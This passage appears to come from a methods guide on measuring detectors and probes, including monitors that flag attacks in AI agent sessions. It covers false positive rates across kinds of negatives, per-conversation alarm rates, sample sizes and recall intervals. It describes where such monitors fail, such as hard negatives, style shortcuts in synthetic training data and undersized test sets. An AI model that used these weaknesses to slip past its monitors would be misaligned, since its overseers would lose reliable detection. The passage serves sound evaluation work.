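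Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into two tests of the measures. They either removed half of a concept's correct labels at random or added as many wrong ones, then checked whether the score fell. It fell reliably for only five of the 18 measures: AUPRC, F1 (which some studies use to score latents on synthetic features), correlation, cosine similarity, and the overlap between the two sets of passages divided by their union. Accuracy and AUROC failed, mainly because of rare concepts.

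They also compared the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They used each measure to score many pairs of neurons and descriptions, then tested how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84. AUROC reached 0.77 and accuracy 0.72.

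Even a good measure can fail if the test passages are badly chosen. Several studies, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, took some test examples from a unit's strongest activations and the rest at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 examples of each kind, correlation no longer reliably detected descriptions that were too broad. In the thulium example, 25 random passages would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any that the description wrongly covers.

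### Which negatives?

A false positive rate depends on which negatives are used to measure it. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions without an attack but 39% of *hard negatives*, harmless sessions that are more difficult to tell from attacks. With 2% of sessions attacked, its precision would be 0.117 if all the negatives were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. The precision of 0.076 came from a mixture in which 27% of the negatives were hard.

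Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of negatives matters as much as prevalence. In their data, replacing ordinary negatives with hard ones lowered precision as much as making attacks about 3.3 times rarer. But prevalence can vary by much more than that, and lowering it from 2% to 0.1% reduced the same detector's precision 19-fold.

Alfano and colleagues' probe showed a larger difference between kinds of negatives. At the same setting, it flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the main test set, which were deliberately challenging, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Using one of these rates to predict false alarms on the other kind of data could give a number about ten times too high or too low.

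Researchers can predict a detector's false positive rate in use by measuring the rate separately for each kind of negative and weighting each result by how common that kind will be. Suppose a thulium probe flags 20% of passages about other rare metals, such as erbium and ytterbium, and 0.001% of everything else that isn't about thulium. If half of the non-thulium questions sent to a metals supplier are about those other metals, the overall false positive rate there is about 10%. If only one non-thulium chatbot message in 100,000 is about them, the rate is about 0.0012%. A random sample of 30,000 chatbot messages would probably include none about those metals, so testing on it wouldn't reveal that the probe confuses them with thulium.

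Negatives can also be too easy if they differ from the positives in style, as in some of the synthetic data used to train probes. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the text of sessions from a synthetic benchmark in which each kind of session had its own wording, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and under 5% of those with an attack. On AgentDojo, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.520, hardly better than guessing.

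### What counts as one case?

A probe can score every token or message, but a false alarm usually interrupts a whole conversation. If a probe has a false positive rate p each time it scores something, and it does so n times in a harmless conversation, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided the errors are independent. Gao gives the example of a 5% rate, which becomes 40% over ten chances and 64% over twenty. In practice, errors in one conversation are often related. At one extreme, the same conversations trigger every false alarm and the rate stays at 5%. At the other, the errors never coincide and the rate over ten chances is 50%. Measurements on separate messages can't show where in this range a detector lies.

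If a detector has 100 independent chances to raise a false flag in each conversation, keeping the rate per conversation at 0.009% requires a rate per chance of about 0.00009%, or roughly one in a million. Setting the threshold on whole conversations is simpler. Alfano and colleagues did this because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in their validation data, counting a conversation as flagged if any part of it crossed the threshold.

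The reported recall at this setting is 93.1%, but it is measured on chunks, meaning individual requests, actions or explanations. The false positive rate of 5.44% is measured on conversations, so the two numbers can't be combined directly to calculate precision. If the probe also caught 93.1% of harmful conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, its precision would be about 0.17% at that false positive rate. At the 0.56% rate for ordinary coding sessions, it would be about 1.6%. A probe with such low precision could still be useful if a slower, more accurate model checked every alarm, but not if each alarm blocked a user.

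### How many test examples?

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n independent negatives. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains, for side effects in medical trials, that the same reasoning works for other confidence levels. For example, the bound at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n.

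To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 negatives without a single false alarm. Gao's exact formula, log(0.05)/log(1 − f), where f is the limit on the rate, gives 29,956. For a limit of 5% it gives 59 negatives, and for 10% it gives 29. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent negatives, too few to certify any threshold at either of those limits, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

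A detector is likely to pass such a test only if its true false-alarm rate is well below the limit. A detector with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would raise three false alarms on average in 30,000 negatives, and would have only a 5% chance of raising none. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. To allow one false alarm and still support the same limit, researchers need about 47,000 negatives.

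The negatives also have to be independent. Thirty thousand messages from 500 conversations provide much less evidence than one message from each of 30,000 conversations, because a single conversation on an unusual topic can trigger many false alarms.

When positives are this rare, zero false positives on a few thousand negatives is weak evidence that a detector is precise. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions. They calculate an upper limit of 0.12% for its false positive rate, slightly above 3/n because they used a two-sided interval. With a recall of 90% and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a false positive rate of 0.12% would mean a precision of about 7%. Under those assumptions, the test result is compatible with any precision from about 7% to 100%.

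Recall depends on the number of positives, which is often tiny. The table gives exact 95% intervals:

| Positives found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Ten positives are too few to distinguish a detector that misses almost nothing from one that misses nearly half, but a small sample can still show that a detector is very bad. Gao's probe found none of 38 positives, so with 95% confidence its recall at the threshold used was below about 8%.

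At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 cases contains three positives on average, and finding ten would take about 100,000 cases. It is more practical to measure recall on positives collected elsewhere and the false positive rate on cases from everyday use, then calculate precision from these two rates and the prevalence. This works if the collected positives resemble the real ones, which is hard to check for a behaviour that almost nobody has observed.

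To imitate a low prevalence, researchers should keep all the positives they have and give each one less weight. Abbasi and colleagues' main test pool had 831 sessions with an attack and 825 without. Discarding attacks to imitate a prevalence of 2% would have left only about 17. An earlier version of their study discarded attacks in this way, and the interval for the detector in the example was 2.46 times as wide as when they kept every attack and reduced its weight.

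Once a detector is in use, people can estimate its precision by reading only the cases it flags. If 50 of 100 randomly chosen flagged cases are real positives, the 95% interval for precision is 40% to 60%. This takes far less work than labelling 30,000 cases, but it gives no information about the positives the detector missed.

### What a study should report

- The threshold, how the researchers chose it, and whether they fixed it before seeing the test data.
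- Recall and false positive rate at that threshold, with intervals and the number of independent positives and negatives.
- Precision at the expected prevalence, or at several values if nobody knows the true one.
- Where the negatives came from, with a separate false positive rate for each kind.
- Whether an alarm counts once per token, message or conversation.
- AUROC, and AUPRC at a stated prevalence, if the study compares detectors.
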